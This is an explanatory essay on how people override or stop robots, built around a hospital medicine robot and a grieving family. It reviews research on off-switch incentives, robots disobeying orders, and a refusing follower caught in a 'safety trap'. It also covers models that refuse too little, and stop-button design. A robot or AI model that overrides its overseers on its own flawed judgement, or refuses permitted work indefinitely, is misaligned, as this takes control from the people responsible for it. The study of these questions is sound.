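# Human Override of Robots in Unforeseen Situations and Unfamiliar Customs

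## What it means to override a robot or depart from its plan

A person overrides a robot by replacing or cancelling what it is doing or is about to do. People need overrides because a robot acts on plans, learned habits and rules set in advance, and it may end up working in a place its designers did not anticipate. The subject belongs mainly to human–robot interaction, which Goodrich and Schultz (2007), in *Human–Robot Interaction*, define as the study of robotic systems for use by or with people. It also draws on anthropology and older research into factory automation.

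Machine Design's *Robots making rounds* explains how the TUG, a robot that carries medicines around a hospital, finds its way. Before it starts work, engineers from the manufacturer, Aethon, map the areas where it will travel and choose a home base, such as the pharmacy. An onboard computer plans routes from that map, and the robot stops when its infrared and ultrasonic sensors detect something in its path, such as a person or a drip stand.

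Suppose that on one ward the quickest way from the lift to the medicine room runs through a day room with a door at each end. One afternoon a patient dies, and the nurses give the day room to the family. The robot sets off on its usual route. Its map doesn't show that the room is different today, and its sensors register a grieving relative in much the same way as a drip stand. If somebody is in the way, the robot's built-in safety response is to stop, which makes things worse because it will then wait in the middle of the room.

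The nurse in charge is an operator, a person with recognised authority to direct the robot, whether on site or remotely. The relatives are bystanders, people near the robot who have no assigned role in its task. What the nurse does next depends on which of five things she wants from the robot.

She can stop the robot. If it were about to hit someone, she would use the emergency stop, which halts dangerous motion and stays in force until somebody deliberately resets it. Here nothing dangerous is happening, and a robot halted just inside the door is still an intrusion.

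She can redirect it, sending it round by the corridor so that the medicines still arrive.

She can correct the robot's route for later runs, because sending it through a day room was perhaps a poor idea to begin with, but the correction may not help with the current run. Corrections can also come indirectly, through the manufacturer. *Robots in organizations* (Mutlu and Forlizzi, 2008) drew on an ethnographic study of a delivery robot in a hospital, and the manufacturer used the findings to improve the design, according to University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Mutlu's work on robots in NewScientist*.

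She can make a one-off exception by telling the robot to keep out of the day room until six o'clock and then go back to normal. Unlike a correction, an exception expires. If the software stores her exception as a correction, the robot will avoid the day room for good. The reverse error would let the robot return the next day to a room it was meant to avoid permanently. A standing instruction to keep out whenever a family has the room would be a local rule, which holds for a particular household, workplace, community or occasion.

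She can instead leave the robot alone and change what she does herself. She might take the family to her office before the robot comes through, and leave the medicines in its drawer until she is free. Nobody has given the robot an order, but its schedule requires a nurse to unload it on arrival, and she is elsewhere. Whether her job allows this depends on her discretion, a worker's recognised freedom to depart from a prescribed step on their own judgement.

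All five are deviations, meaning that a person departs from the plan, rule or role that the robot expects, whether or not anyone stops the robot. Moving the family is a deviation but not an override.

Designers who provide only a way to stop a robot leave people badly equipped to override it in other ways. Something close to the ward example happened in 2005 at the University of California San Francisco Medical Center, when a medicine robot called Waldo went past the pharmacy and into a room where a physician was treating a cancer patient. It would not leave, and the patient fled. The story comes from Engadget's *Robot revolt at San Francisco hospital!* (2005), a jokey news item that gives no cause and raises the question of whether these machines have an off switch. An off switch would have left Waldo in the examining room, when the people there needed a way to send it out.

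### Why designers cannot list every situation

Adding mourning families to the list of things the robot must allow for would not remove the difficulty, which lies with the list itself. The classic account of this difficulty is *Plans and Situated Actions* (Suchman, 1985), an anthropologist's study of a large photocopier at Xerox's research center in Palo Alto. The photocopier had a computerised "expert" to guide its users, and its designers had built into it the common assumption that people have a plan in their heads that directs what they do.

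Suchman argued that this gets the relation between plans and action wrong. She opens with the anthropologist Thomas Gladwin's contrast between two ways of navigating at sea. The European navigator charts a course and relates every move to it; if something unexpected happens, he must alter the plan before he responds. The navigator from Truk, in the Pacific, sets off towards an objective and steers by wind, waves, stars and the sound of water on the hull. He can point to his destination at any moment but cannot describe his course. Suchman claims that all human action, including the European navigator's, is fundamentally like the Trukese navigator's. A plan is a resource that people consult before, during and after acting, but it neither determines nor fully describes what they do.

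Plans are still worth having. Suchman compares a plan to a map, which can leave out most of the terrain because the traveller can see the terrain too. Although it looks like a defect, a plan's vagueness makes it useful to somebody who can look around. A delivery robot with a stored map resembles the European navigator, except that the navigator can look up from his chart and notice things nobody thought to put on it.

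Suchman argued that more detail would not close the gap. Researchers in the 1970s had tried to store everyday knowledge as scripts for situations such as restaurant visits and birthday parties, each with its typical obstacles and their remedies. She objected that any such list is incomplete, and that any rule for deciding what belongs on it relies on further unstated judgement. She cites an exercise in which the sociologist Harold Garfinkel had his students write down a short conversation and, beside it, what the speakers had actually understood by it. The more precision he demanded, the more there was to explain, until the students gave up. Instructions are incomplete in the same way, because each ends in an unstated "etcetera" that the person following them has to fill in.

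Suppose the new rule is that the ward robot keeps out of the day room while a family is mourning there. The rule doesn't settle whether relatives laughing over old photographs are mourning, or whether it still applies when the robot is carrying a painkiller for somebody in the next bay. Each answer is a further rule with unclear cases of its own, and mourning is only one of very many situations that need rules. *Evaluating Nursing Work Systems and Identifying Barriers for Robotic Technology Integration*, by Georgadarellis, Benjamin and colleagues, reports 53 hours of observation in an American hospital, where patients and staff had varied languages, cultures and religions, and the units had no common layout. One patient asked for a walker to get to the restroom and, halfway there, wanted a wheelchair instead. The same machine can meet quite different conditions even within one hospital. Boinot's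 *A robot as a co-worker?*, summarising Mutlu and Forlizzi's study, reports that the delivery robot suited the post-natal unit, where emergencies were rarer and staff juggled fewer tasks, but clashed with the work in oncology.

In *Human-Machine Reconfigurations*, an expanded edition published in 2007, Suchman held that her argument about a 1980s photocopier still applied, because a machine has access to much less of the unfolding situation than the people around it. The photocopier registered only those user actions that changed its own state. A modern robot with cameras takes in far more and need not rely on a hand-written list, so that part of the argument has weakened. The part about access has weakened less. The nurse knows that the room is out of bounds because a colleague told her at the bedside ten minutes ago, and better cameras would not give the robot that information. Lists are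 still worth writing because mealtimes and locked doors recur every day, and each one added to the map removes an occasion for an override.

### What automation leaves to people

If the list is never complete, somebody has to handle the cases it leaves out. In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Bainbridge (1983) described how this affects that person, writing about chemical plants and similar process industries, with examples from the flight deck. Designers in these settings tended to regard human operators as unreliable and inefficient, so they automated whatever they could. The operator was left with the tasks the designers could not think how to automate, an arbitrary collection for which they had often provided little support.

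Those tasks are hard and rarely come up. Manual skill and knowledge both fade without use, so an experienced operator who has spent months watching an automatic system may now be an inexperienced one. A person who takes over suddenly also has no feel for the system's current state. Bainbridge mentions manual operators who came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get that feel. Takeovers usually happen when something has gone wrong, so the operator needs more skill than usual when he has less. Watching continuously doesn't solve the problem, because even a highly motivated person cannot keep up effective attention for much more than half an hour when almost nothing happens. Written procedures don't solve it either. Bainbridge thought it ironic to train people to follow instructions and then rely on them to supply the intelligence. The most successful automated systems,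 which rarely need a person to step in, may require the most spending on training.

Bainbridge's argument about chemical plants needs some adjusting for a hospital ward. The nurse routinely uses her judgement about grieving families, and the robot does not erode it, but she lacks practice with the robot. She may have last sent it down another corridor a year ago, and she has to remember how while a relative is looking at her. For robots among the public, Bainbridge's point applies most to the controls, which have to work for someone who has half forgotten them. It also applies to judgement wherever the robot has taken over the skilled work itself, as when a remote operator must suddenly steer a vehicle that normally steers itself.

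### Who controls the robot, and when

How much a person must do to intervene depends on how the designers divided control between the person and the robot. The usual arrangements range from a robot that a person steers throughout to one that nobody steers.

| Arrangement | Who steers from moment to moment | What an override involves |
|---|---|---|
| Direct control | A person, often at a distance | Nothing extra; the person simply steers elsewhere |
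| Shared control | Person and robot at the same time | A stronger command from the person, or a smaller share for the robot |
| Supervision with override | The robot, while a person monitors it | A stop, a new instruction, or a handover, meaning a transfer of control to the person |
| Full autonomy | The robot, with nobody assigned to monitor it | No planned means; people work around the robot or intervene physically |

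Shared control is the least intuitive of these, and it has a simple formula. Farhadi, Rabiee and colleagues (2025), in *Human-Centered Shared Autonomy for Motor Planning, Learning, and Control Applications*, give the common version, a weighted sum:

final command = (1 − α) × person's command + α × robot's command

The arbitration weight, α, gives the person full control at 0 and the robot full control at 1. Suppose the nurse pushes a handle that commands 0.4 metres per second to the left, towards the corridor, while the robot's own command is 0.2 metres per second to the right, towards the day room. With α at 0.5, the robot moves left at 0.1 metres per second. Once α exceeds two thirds, it moves right, against her push. A designer who set the weight high to make driving smoother may therefore have disabled an override without intending to.

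In classic supervision, people allocate tasks to machines and then monitor them, but the person or machine best suited to a task can change from one hour to the next. In *Coactive Design*, Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2014) reviewed systems that shift the division of work as they run, under names such as adjustable autonomy, and identified the main difficulty as knowing what to adjust and when. They preferred to start from how people and robots depend on each other, and derived three requirements: people must be able to observe the robot, predict it and direct it. An override button on the ward meets only the last requirement, so a nurse who cannot tell that the robot is heading for the day room will press it too late.

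The table also doesn't show that one robot can fall under different arrangements for different people. For example, a technician may supervise a robot from a control room, but it might as well be fully autonomous for a family in the day room who have no controls and no one to call.

### Fixed programs and learned models

How people can override a robot depends as much on its software as on how control is divided. Older robots follow fixed programs. *Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025) gives the example of Unimate, an early factory robot that ran set sequences. Engineers could read its logic and override its behaviour by changing the code or stepping in physically. Many newer robots run on a vision-language model, a neural network trained on images and text. It takes in the camera picture and an instruction in ordinary words, and produces the next step of a plan or, after further training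 on recorded robot movements, motor commands. Since the instruction is part of the input, a nurse can say "not through the day room this afternoon" and change the route without reprogramming the robot. But nobody can tell from the network's billions of learned numbers what the robot will do with that sentence, and a slightly different wording may produce a different route.

The nurse can be fairly sure what a robot with a fixed program will do, but she may have no way to tell it to do something else. If the robot uses a learned model, she can tell it almost anything, but then has to check that it has interpreted "this afternoon" as ending when she meant.

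### What an override lets in

Each of these options returns some judgement to people, who can make mistakes. The nurse who sends the robot round by the corridor may not know that its drawer holds a drug another patient needs within ten minutes. She may also forget to cancel the exception, so that the robot carries medicines by the longer route for a month. A visitor may press the stop button out of boredom.

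Fewer overrides would not necessarily mean fewer human errors. Bainbridge pointed out that designers make errors too, and that these can be a major source of operating problems. It is hard to say how major, because people who had collected figures were reluctant to publish them, as the numbers were difficult to interpret. A robot without an override still relies on human judgement, exercised in advance by people who never saw the room. A person on the spot can at least see who is sitting there, though they may be hurried, ill-informed or mischievous.

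Designers can guard against some bad orders by having the robot refuse or alter a command that would defeat the person's own purpose. Roboticists call this intelligent disobedience. But the robot's judgment depends on how accurately it models the situation, and on the afternoon in question its model includes a day room but no mourners.

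## Deciding when a person's order should prevail over the robot's judgement

Suppose the nurse tells the medicine robot to take the corridor, but its planner still scores the day room as the better route. The designer has to decide in advance whether the robot will follow the nurse or the planner. Much of the reasoning about this choice relies on two small mathematical models. Both assume that the robot's software aims at whatever is best for the person, so if the robot and the person disagree, one of them has made a mistake.

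### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) presents the simpler model. A robot considering an action has three options. It can act at once without giving the person a say, switch itself off, which has a value of 0, or defer by announcing the action and waiting for the person to either allow it or switch the robot off.

Say the action is worth +10 to the person with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is then worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average. A person who never errs would allow the action when it is good and block it when it is bad, so deferring to her is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6. If she gives the wrong answer with probability e, she blocks some good actions and lets some bad ones through:

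value of deferring = 0.6 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.4 × e × 10 = 6 − 10e

When the possible gain and loss are the same size, deferring to a person is better than acting alone as long as the person is less likely to be wrong than the robot. If the robot has a 40 per cent chance of being wrong, even a person who errs one time in three is worth deferring to. If the robot's chance of being wrong is only 5 per cent, the person would have to err less than 5 per cent of the time.

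Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that deferring to a person who never errs is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better whenever the robot's estimate leaves some chance of both a good and a bad outcome. If the person presses the off switch, that is evidence that the action was bad, so a robot built to serve the person has reason to leave the switch working. That incentive shrinks as the robot becomes more certain or the person more erratic. For example, they think a toddler riding alone to preschool in a self-driving car should not have an off switch, because the car's task is clear and the toddler's judgement is poor.

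A designer might try to make a robot obedient by keeping it unsure of everything. In simulations, this made the robot more likely to wait but less useful, and the loss of usefulness grew with the number of actions it had to choose from.

A hospital delivery robot cannot disable its own stop button, so for this kind of machine the game is mainly useful for working out when the software should wait for a person. That use requires relaxing two of the game's assumptions.

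The case for deferring to a person depends partly on the robot receiving the answer correctly. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) points out that a robot may mishear "yes" as "no". Neth describes an assistant deciding whether to book a hotel whose value to the assistant's owner could lie anywhere from −10 to 90, all equally likely. Booking outright is worth 40 and asking first is worth 40.5, so mishearing slightly more than 1 per cent of the answers would wipe out the gain of 0.5. On a noisy ward, the case for deferring is therefore stronger if people answer by pressing a button than by speaking into a microphone.

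The game also assumes that the person knows everything relevant. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) dropped that assumption in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*. In their example, a person wants to delete some files and knows whether her computer runs the old or the new operating system. Her assistant knows only which system the deletion code is for. Code for the old system fails on the new one, which loses the pair 1 point, but code for the new system crashes the old one, which loses them 5. If the assistant always asks before running the code, they average 1 point. They do best, averaging 1.75, if it asks only about code for the new system, where a mistake would lose more, and runs code for the old system without asking.

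Garber and colleagues also proved that if either side can pass on everything it has observed, the other side can safely make every decision. The nurse knows about the family, and the robot has a record of the urgent drug in its drawer. If its screen shows her that the drug is due in ten minutes, she can decide knowing both facts, and the designer doesn't need a rule about when to disobey her. But the message has to be complete, because they also found cases in which a limited exchange of information made it optimal for the assistant to defer less.

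### What happens when the robot's model leaves something out

Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, modelled a person who supervises a robot over many steps. At each step the person orders an action, and the robot either carries it out or does something else. The value of an action is a weighted sum of its features, such as the minutes it takes and how close it brings the robot to people. The person knows the right weights but sometimes gives a poor order. The robot does not have the weights and estimates them from the orders, a technique called inverse reinforcement learning. Two quantities describe the result:

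obedience = the probability that the robot does what the person ordered

autonomy advantage = the average value of what the robot does − the average value of what the person ordered

A blindly obedient robot has an obedience of 1 and an autonomy advantage of 0, because it repeats the person's mistakes. To do better, a robot must sometimes disobey. The main theorem covers a robot that takes its average estimate of the weights, given all the orders so far, and picks the action that scores best on it. If its model is correct, this robot never does worse on average than a blindly obedient one. It can always obey, so it disobeys only when another action scores better on its estimate, and with a correct model, disobeying in those cases improves the outcome on average. The two robots perform equally well only if they behave identically, which happens when the person never errs.

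As the robot learns, it obeys less often, until it follows only the orders that are actually best. When people make more mistakes, the robot has more room to improve on their orders, but it learns from them more slowly.

This argument for disobedient robots depends on a correct model, which designers cannot be sure of supplying. Milli and colleagues ran simulations with ten possible actions and ten features, then removed features from the robot's model. The robot became less obedient than it should have been, and its autonomy advantage could turn negative, meaning that blind obedience would have served the person better. Adding irrelevant features did much less harm. It made the robot more obedient than necessary, but the robot still outperformed blind obedience. Milli and colleagues therefore advise designers to err towards including extra features.

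On the ward, suppose the robot's list contains only travel time and the risk of collision. The two routes are equally safe and the day room saves two minutes, so the robot scores the day room at 2 and the corridor at 0. The nurse orders the corridor. The robot has inferred from her past orders that she values speed and occasionally makes mistakes, so it treats this order as a probable mistake. But the day room route means driving through a bereaved family, which should lower its score by, say, 20. Because the list omits this harm, the robot's software calculates an autonomy advantage of 2 when the true figure is −18.

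An unfamiliar custom raises the same problem. In a household where nobody walks in front of a person at prayer, a robot whose model doesn't include this custom treats going around the person as wasted time. In both cases the order looks mistaken to the robot because the person has considered something the designers did not foresee. The robot therefore has the strongest reason to obey when its designers failed to foresee the situation, provided that the person giving the order can see what its model lacks. A technician watching a map from another building may know no more about the mourners than the robot's software does.

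Milli and colleagues also offer a test for missing features based on maximum likelihood, which finds the weights that make the person's orders most probable. Given a single order, this method should nearly always find weights that make that order the best choice. If it cannot, the list of features is probably too short.

Suppose a robot can take three routes to the medicine room. The day room takes one minute and passes one person, the corridor takes two minutes and passes two people, and the basement takes three minutes and passes three. The nurse orders the robot to take the corridor. The day room is best if she prefers short, uncrowded trips, and the basement is best if she prefers long, crowded ones, which is implausible. No weighting of time and people makes the corridor best, so she must care about something else.

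The robot runs this check during a trial period in which it obeys every order. For each order, it works out whether weights estimated from that order alone would have led it to the same action. If the share of matches is noticeably below 1, it keeps obeying after the trial. Otherwise it starts to use its own estimates. With a trial of ten orders, the robot did better than one that skipped the check when features were missing, and just as well when none were.

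The test is weak when the list of features is long. With ten actions and nine features, some set of weights can almost always make any one of the ten actions rank highest, so a robot that lacked only the tenth feature would pass. Ten ordinary orders also can't reveal a missing feature that never came up in them. For example, a robot might complete its trial without meeting a bereaved family, then meet its first one the following week.

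Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, look for gaps in demonstrations. People tend to handle a feature consistently when they are attending to it, so if a feature varies widely across their demonstrations, they may not have taught it properly. The robot names that feature in ordinary language and asks for demonstrations that address it. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) uses this kind of detection to choose which preferences to ask people about. However, it assumes a list of candidate features, such as noise or distance, so the robot could not ask about mourning unless somebody had already listed it.

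Even with a complete list, a robot that only infers what people want can be impossible to correct. In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026) give the example of a person and a robot taking turns to place blocks, where only the person knows which of two shapes they are building. The robot interprets each of her moves as if she were working alone. If it starts more than two-thirds confident in the wrong shape, neither of her sensible moves will stop it from finishing that shape. For example, if it gives the right shape a probability of one quarter, her most informative move raises that probability only to 0.4, and it must exceed 0.5 for the robot to build the right shape. Their solution is for the robot to assume that she chooses her moves partly to inform it. An explicit order is cruder, but it doesn't depend on the robot's theory of how she places blocks.

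### The case for refusing

A blind person tells a guide dog to go forward, and the dog stays put because a car is coming. Trainers teach dogs to do this, and it is the standard example of intelligent disobedience. Mirsky (2025), in *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience*, argues that robots should be able to do the same, since strict obedience limits what a machine can contribute to a team. Mirsky sets out five steps, from a framework developed earlier with Peter Stone:

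1. Hold on to the standing goal, which is to keep the handler safe.
2. Work out what the handler wants now, which is to cross the road.
3. Infer how the handler means to do it, which is by walking straight ahead.
4. Check that plan against both goals. The approaching car makes it unsafe.
5. Mediate, by suggesting another plan, asking a question or, if necessary, refusing.

How far the disobedience goes depends on how much autonomy the machine has. Mirsky's scale has six levels.

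| Level of autonomy | Example | What disobedience would look like |
|---|---|---|
| 0: none | A factory arm repeats a fixed sequence | None, though a fault may look like defiance |
| 1: support | A grammar checker suggests corrections | It corrects a critical error in a legal document after the user has dismissed the suggestion |
| 2: occasional | A robot vacuum cleans a room but needs help with new obstacles | It refuses to carry on when a small animal is in the way |
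| 3: limited | A surgical robot sutures and hands complications to the surgeon | It pauses the surgeon's own suturing when it detects bleeding |
| 4: full, within constraints | A warehouse robot manages stock inside a fence | It breaks through the fence to take explosives away from a fire |
| 5: full | A farming system plans and runs the whole farm | It switches to a crop outside its mission |

A guide dog that refuses to step off the kerb is at level 2, and one that pulls its handler around an obstacle is at level 3. A ward robot that refused to drive into somebody would also be at level 2, and one that broke a no-entry rule because a delivery seemed urgent would be at level 4. Mirsky found little disobedience of that kind in existing systems, and recommends starting with fully cooperative tasks, setting clear limits and leaving ultimate control with the human designers.

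A robot may have reasons unrelated to danger for refusing an order. Briggs and Scheutz (2015), in *Sorry, I Can't Do That*, list five conditions that an order should meet before a robot accepts it. The robot must know how to carry out the order, be physically able to, and be free to do so now. The speaker's role must oblige the robot to comply, and the action must not break a norm. Their software distinguishes supervisors, who can give ordinary orders, from administrators, who can also give certain orders that supervisors cannot.

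In one demonstration, a small humanoid robot stood near the edge of a surface. When a person told it to walk forward, it refused because its sonar detected no support ahead. The person repeated the order, and the robot objected that walking was unsafe. The person then promised to catch it, and it walked forward. Refusing gave the person a chance to supply a fact the robot lacked. However, the robot accepted the promise without checking it, so walking would have been unsafe if the person had lied.

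*Why and How Robots Should Say 'No'* (Briggs, Williams and colleagues, 2021) uses three invented cases to show what happens when a robot ignores roles. It follows a stranger down the street because the stranger asked it to. It leaves the common room of a care home, where it is on duty, to help one resident. When a contractor asks for another floor plank, it tears one off the neighbour's fence. Blind obedience to everybody is plainly a bad policy, and Milli and colleagues' argument does not support it, because their model has only one supervisor, who knows what matters.

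### When the refusal is the mistake

The argument for intelligent disobedience relies on the robot having better information than the person. *The Intelligent Disobedience Game* (Hornig and Mirsky, 2026) makes this assumption explicit in a game where a leader proposes actions and a follower obeys or disobeys. The leader can recognise an action that reaches the goal but cannot tell harmful actions from harmless ones, while the follower can do both. The follower's best policy is then to block only the harmful actions, and the pair reach the goal whenever a safe path exists. But because the follower is rewarded for preventing harm, it also has an incentive to steer towards what Hornig and Mirsky call a safety trap, where it can keep refusing harmful proposals forever and the leader never reaches the goal.

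When the robot's model lacks a relevant feature, we can't assume that the robot will recognise harm. A guide dog can see a car that its handler can't, but on the afternoon of the death, the nurse can see the problem and the robot can't. Mirsky's five steps would not help, because each would run as designed and the robot would still respond wrongly. Its standing goal is to deliver medicines safely and on time, so when the nurse wants it in the corridor, the software infers that she has overlooked the shortcut. It finds a conflict with punctuality and mediates by proposing the day room, which leaves the nurse arguing with a robot in front of the family.

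She may also give way when the robot objects. Briggs and colleagues describe an experiment in which people told a robot to knock down towers of drinks cans, including a red one they had just watched it finish building. The robot protested whenever they chose the red tower, though it would have complied after three repeated requests. Nearly everyone who heard the protest while other towers were still standing chose one of those instead, and between a third and a half of participants ended the task before the robot stopped refusing. Briggs and colleagues find this encouraging because it suggests that a robot can talk people out of doing wrong. But the result doesn't suggest that the objection had to be a good one, so a robot that objected to the corridor might be just as persuasive.

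Many newer robots take their orders through general-purpose language models, which refuse too little. *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026) tested such models on 6,069 instructions that a robot ought to decline. The best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, declined 39 per cent. In *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms* (2026), seven leading models refused 73 per cent of harmful requests in text but only 18 to 25 per cent when controlling a simulated two-armed robot. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol refused every request in text but none when controlling a real robot. The models often refused because they were unsure what an object was, with little regard to the harm. A robot that refuses for that reason may reject a harmless order because the object is unfamiliar, yet carry out a dangerous one if it recognises the object.

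Models are getting better, in some respects, at refusing unsafe orders. *Inspect Robots* (2026) tested six recent models on four unsafe instructions, with 20 trials of each, and four of the models usually refused to mutilate a human-shaped doll. When *HazardArena* (2026) added examples of refusal to the training of a model that controls a robot arm, hazardous completions fell from 39.6 to 0.4 per cent, while success on safe tasks stayed at around 46 per cent. However, such examples can only cover hazards that somebody has thought of.

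These results favour dividing authority by subject. The robot's objection deserves weight on matters that its sensors and records cover better than a person's eyes do, such as a drop in front of its wheels, a person behind it or the contents of its drawer. The person should prevail on what a room is being used for or what would give offence. When an order involves both kinds of matter, the robot can "pause and assess", a phrase that *R-HTN* (2026) borrows from the writer Ira Chaleff. It holds off, as a guide dog waits for a gap in the traffic, and still aims to do what the person wanted.

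### Who may order what on the ward

The harm done by a mistaken order varies with the kind of order. Suppose a needless stop does 1 unit of harm, through delay, and ignoring a necessary stop does 100, through injury. Obeying a stop order is then better on average whenever the chance that it is necessary exceeds 1 in 101. Suppose instead that somebody asks the robot to exceed its speed limit near people, which brings 1 unit of benefit if the way is clear and does 100 units of harm if it isn't. Obeying is then better on average only if the chance that the way is clear exceeds 100 in 101.

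A child who presses stop for fun nineteen times out of twenty should still be able to stop the robot, but even a careful nurse should not be able to lift its speed limit in a busy corridor. A toddler in a self-driving car is a different case, because a car that halts in traffic endangers its passenger, while a slow delivery robot that halts is usually just in the way.

*Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines* (Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues, 2026) sorts a robot's refusals by reason to determine which ones a person may overrule. A person may overrule a refusal that protects only that person, but not one that protects others nearby, who have not agreed to the risk. In an emergency, a person may overrule refusals that protect the machine or save time. If the robot objects that an order is illegal, unethical or antisocial, the person may dispute the objection and insist on the order. The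 robot must always give its reason, and the person must show authority and accept liability. On a hospital ward, the liability requirement excludes many people, because a confused patient cannot meaningfully accept liability and a visitor cannot accept it on the hospital's behalf.

Hospitals already rank people by their authority over some machines. *A Voice-Interactive Multi-Agent System for Smart Operating Rooms* (2026) puts administrators at level 4, surgeons and anaesthetists at 3, nurses at 1 and unidentified speakers at 0. Administrators, surgeons and anaesthetists can direct the surgical workflow and nurses cannot, but anyone can control devices such as the lights. A single ranking like this would suit the medicine robot badly, because the technician should have priority over the nurse on motor settings but not in decisions about the day room, where the nurse should have priority.

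A person's rank also doesn't settle whose interests the robot serves. Arnold and Scheutz, in *Beyond Moral Dilemmas*, ask whether a care robot works for the patient, for the provider or relatives who bought it, or for the wider community. The medicine robot belongs to the hospital, but a patient has a strong claim over what happens at their own bedside.

Changes to rules need particular care because they stay in effect after the situation that prompted them. *Who Should I Believe?* (2025), a study of healthcare robots in the home, warns that one family member may change the settings without the others noticing. *Extended Reality as a Mediation Layer for Situated Human Control* (2026) recommends displaying who currently has authority over a robot, for what and for how long. On the ward, the robot's screen could show "Day room closed until 6 pm" with the nurse's name beside it.

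No one should be able to change a robot's safety limits by talking to it. *CRAFT* (2026), a software framework for robots, keeps the site's rules in a separate store, and no proposal from a learned model can relax them. A visitor who persuades the language model to hurry can therefore change only what it proposes.

The following table applies all this to the medicine robot as a worked example. A hospital might reasonably fill in some cells differently.

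| Person | Stop | Redirect | Change a rule | Lift a safety limit | What the robot may refuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse in charge | Yes | Yes, anywhere on the ward | Yes, for this ward, with an end time unless she makes it permanent | No | Moves that would endanger somebody. It may query an order once if a drug would arrive late |
| Patient | Yes | Away from themselves or out of their room | Only for their own bedside, once a nurse confirms | No | Opening the drawer, or leaving its round to run an errand |
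| Visitor | Yes | Out of the room they are in | No; the robot passes the request to a nurse | No | Every other order |
| Child | Yes | Away from themselves | No | No | Every other order. Repeated stops alert a nurse |
| Technician | Yes | Yes, during maintenance | Yes, for maps and routes, with the ward's agreement | Yes, with the robot out of service and nobody nearby | Lifting a limit while its sensors detect people |

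Everyone listed in the table can at least stop the robot and make it back away. The patient and physician who met Waldo in San Francisco needed to be able to make it back away.

Milli and colleagues' result applies most directly to the nurse's row. She can overrule the robot on any question of what the ward needs, and it may query her only about something in its records that she may not have seen. She might be glad to leave ordinary routing to the robot but still need the final say about the day room. The table doesn't settle disagreements between people in the same row, such as relatives who want different things done in the room, because those depend more on custom than on rank.

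On the afternoon of the death, the nurse orders the robot to take the corridor. Its screen shows that one drug is due in ten minutes and that the corridor will take four, and she confirms. If the lift were out of service and the detour took fifteen minutes, the screen would show that instead, and she could take the drug from the drawer and carry it herself. A relative who finds the robot at the day room door can send it away without asking anyone. If he then tells it to open the drawer because his mother's painkillers are in there, it refuses and calls the nurse.

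## Giving people a way to stop a robot safely

Letting everyone on the ward stop the robot is useful only if it stops in time and without harming anyone. A stop happens in stages. Somebody notices a danger and reaches a control, a signal travels to the robot, and the robot comes to rest in its safe state, the condition in which it harms nobody. The stop then latches, meaning that it stays in force until an operator resets it. News reports from 2026 describe several humanoid robots that people struggled to stop, and the trouble arose at different stages.

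### Noticing the danger

A person triggers an emergency stop, usually by hitting a red button, whereas a protective stop is automatic. For example, a light curtain is a row of infrared beams across an opening, and a machine behind it halts when somebody breaks a beam.

Under ISO 13850, the international standard for emergency stops, an emergency stop button supplements other safeguards rather than replacing them. Ding, Cui and colleagues (2026) followed this principle in the test cell they built for a humanoid at Siemens, described in *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots*. They relied mainly on a light curtain and the layout of the workspace, with the button as a backup.

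The main reason for this ranking is that people react slowly. Suppose a robot is moving at 1.5 metres per second, a brisk walking pace, when a nurse sees that it is about to hit a patient. Her hand is already on the stop button, and she presses it after 0.7 seconds. The electronics take another 0.2 seconds, and the robot then brakes at 2 metres per second squared.

stopping distance = speed × (reaction time + system delay) + speed² ÷ (2 × deceleration)

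= 1.5 × (0.7 + 0.2) + 1.5² ÷ (2 × 2) = 1.35 + 0.56 ≈ 1.9 metres

The robot covers more than half of that distance before she has pressed anything. Changing one number at a time gives an idea of what a designer can gain or lose:

| Change to the example | Stopping distance |
|---|---|
| None | 1.9 m |
| The button is two seconds' walk away | 4.9 m |
| The robot brakes twice as hard | 1.6 m |
| A sensor triggers the stop, with no human reaction time | 0.9 m |
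| The robot travels at half the speed | 0.8 m |

Stronger brakes shorten a robot's stopping distance only slightly, and they may throw off its load. Halving the speed more than halves the stopping distance and gives people longer to notice that something is wrong.

ISO 10218, the industrial robot standard revised in 2025, includes several ways to protect people who share a space with a robot without relying on anyone to spot the danger. Under speed and separation monitoring, the robot slows as a person approaches and stops if the person gets too close. Under a monitored stop, it holds still while somebody is in its workspace. Power and force limiting caps how hard the robot can press or strike.

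But a protective stop responds only to what its sensor was chosen to detect. The medicine robot can detect a patient in its path, but probably not an infusion tube that has caught on its back corner and is pulling at the patient's arm. A nurse can see that at once, so the robot still needs a stop button for dangers its designers did not anticipate.

### Reaching the control

In early 2026, a humanoid robot was dancing for customers at a Haidilao hot pot restaurant in Cupertino, California. Euronews (2026) described a video in which it smashed plates and flung chopsticks. According to Ngo (2026), in *Dancing humanoid robot loses control, knocks over tableware*, an employee said that somebody had accidentally switched it to a more vigorous dance. In eWeek's *Dancing Robot Goes Haywire at California Restaurant, Sends Plates and Food Flying*, the company said that the robot was performing preprogrammed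 moves too close to a table because a guest had asked to have it there, and that it had not malfunctioned.

On either account the robot was doing what its program specified, so fault-detection software would have found nothing wrong. The staff could see the problem immediately but had no quick way to stop the robot. Ngo reports that one worker held on to it while trying to reach its control app, and two more had to help. TechCentral.ie's *The robot didn't go rogue*, a trade-press column, blames the lack of a big red button. A button on the robot's back would have been quicker than an app, but anyone pressing it would have had to get past the arms. A robot with moving limbs therefore needs one stop button on its body and another outside its reach.

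In Shaoxing, China, on 7 September 2026, a humanoid robot kicked the remote control out of an engineer's hand just after he had started its program. adn Noticias' *¿Ataque de robot humanoide?* (2026) reports that he dodged another movement, recovered the remote and backed away. He was unhurt, according to Adevărul's *Roboții umanoizi încep să creeze probleme* (2026), which cites Reuters. The footage doesn't show why the robot moved towards him. If the remote was the only stop control, nobody could have stopped the robot until he picked it up again.

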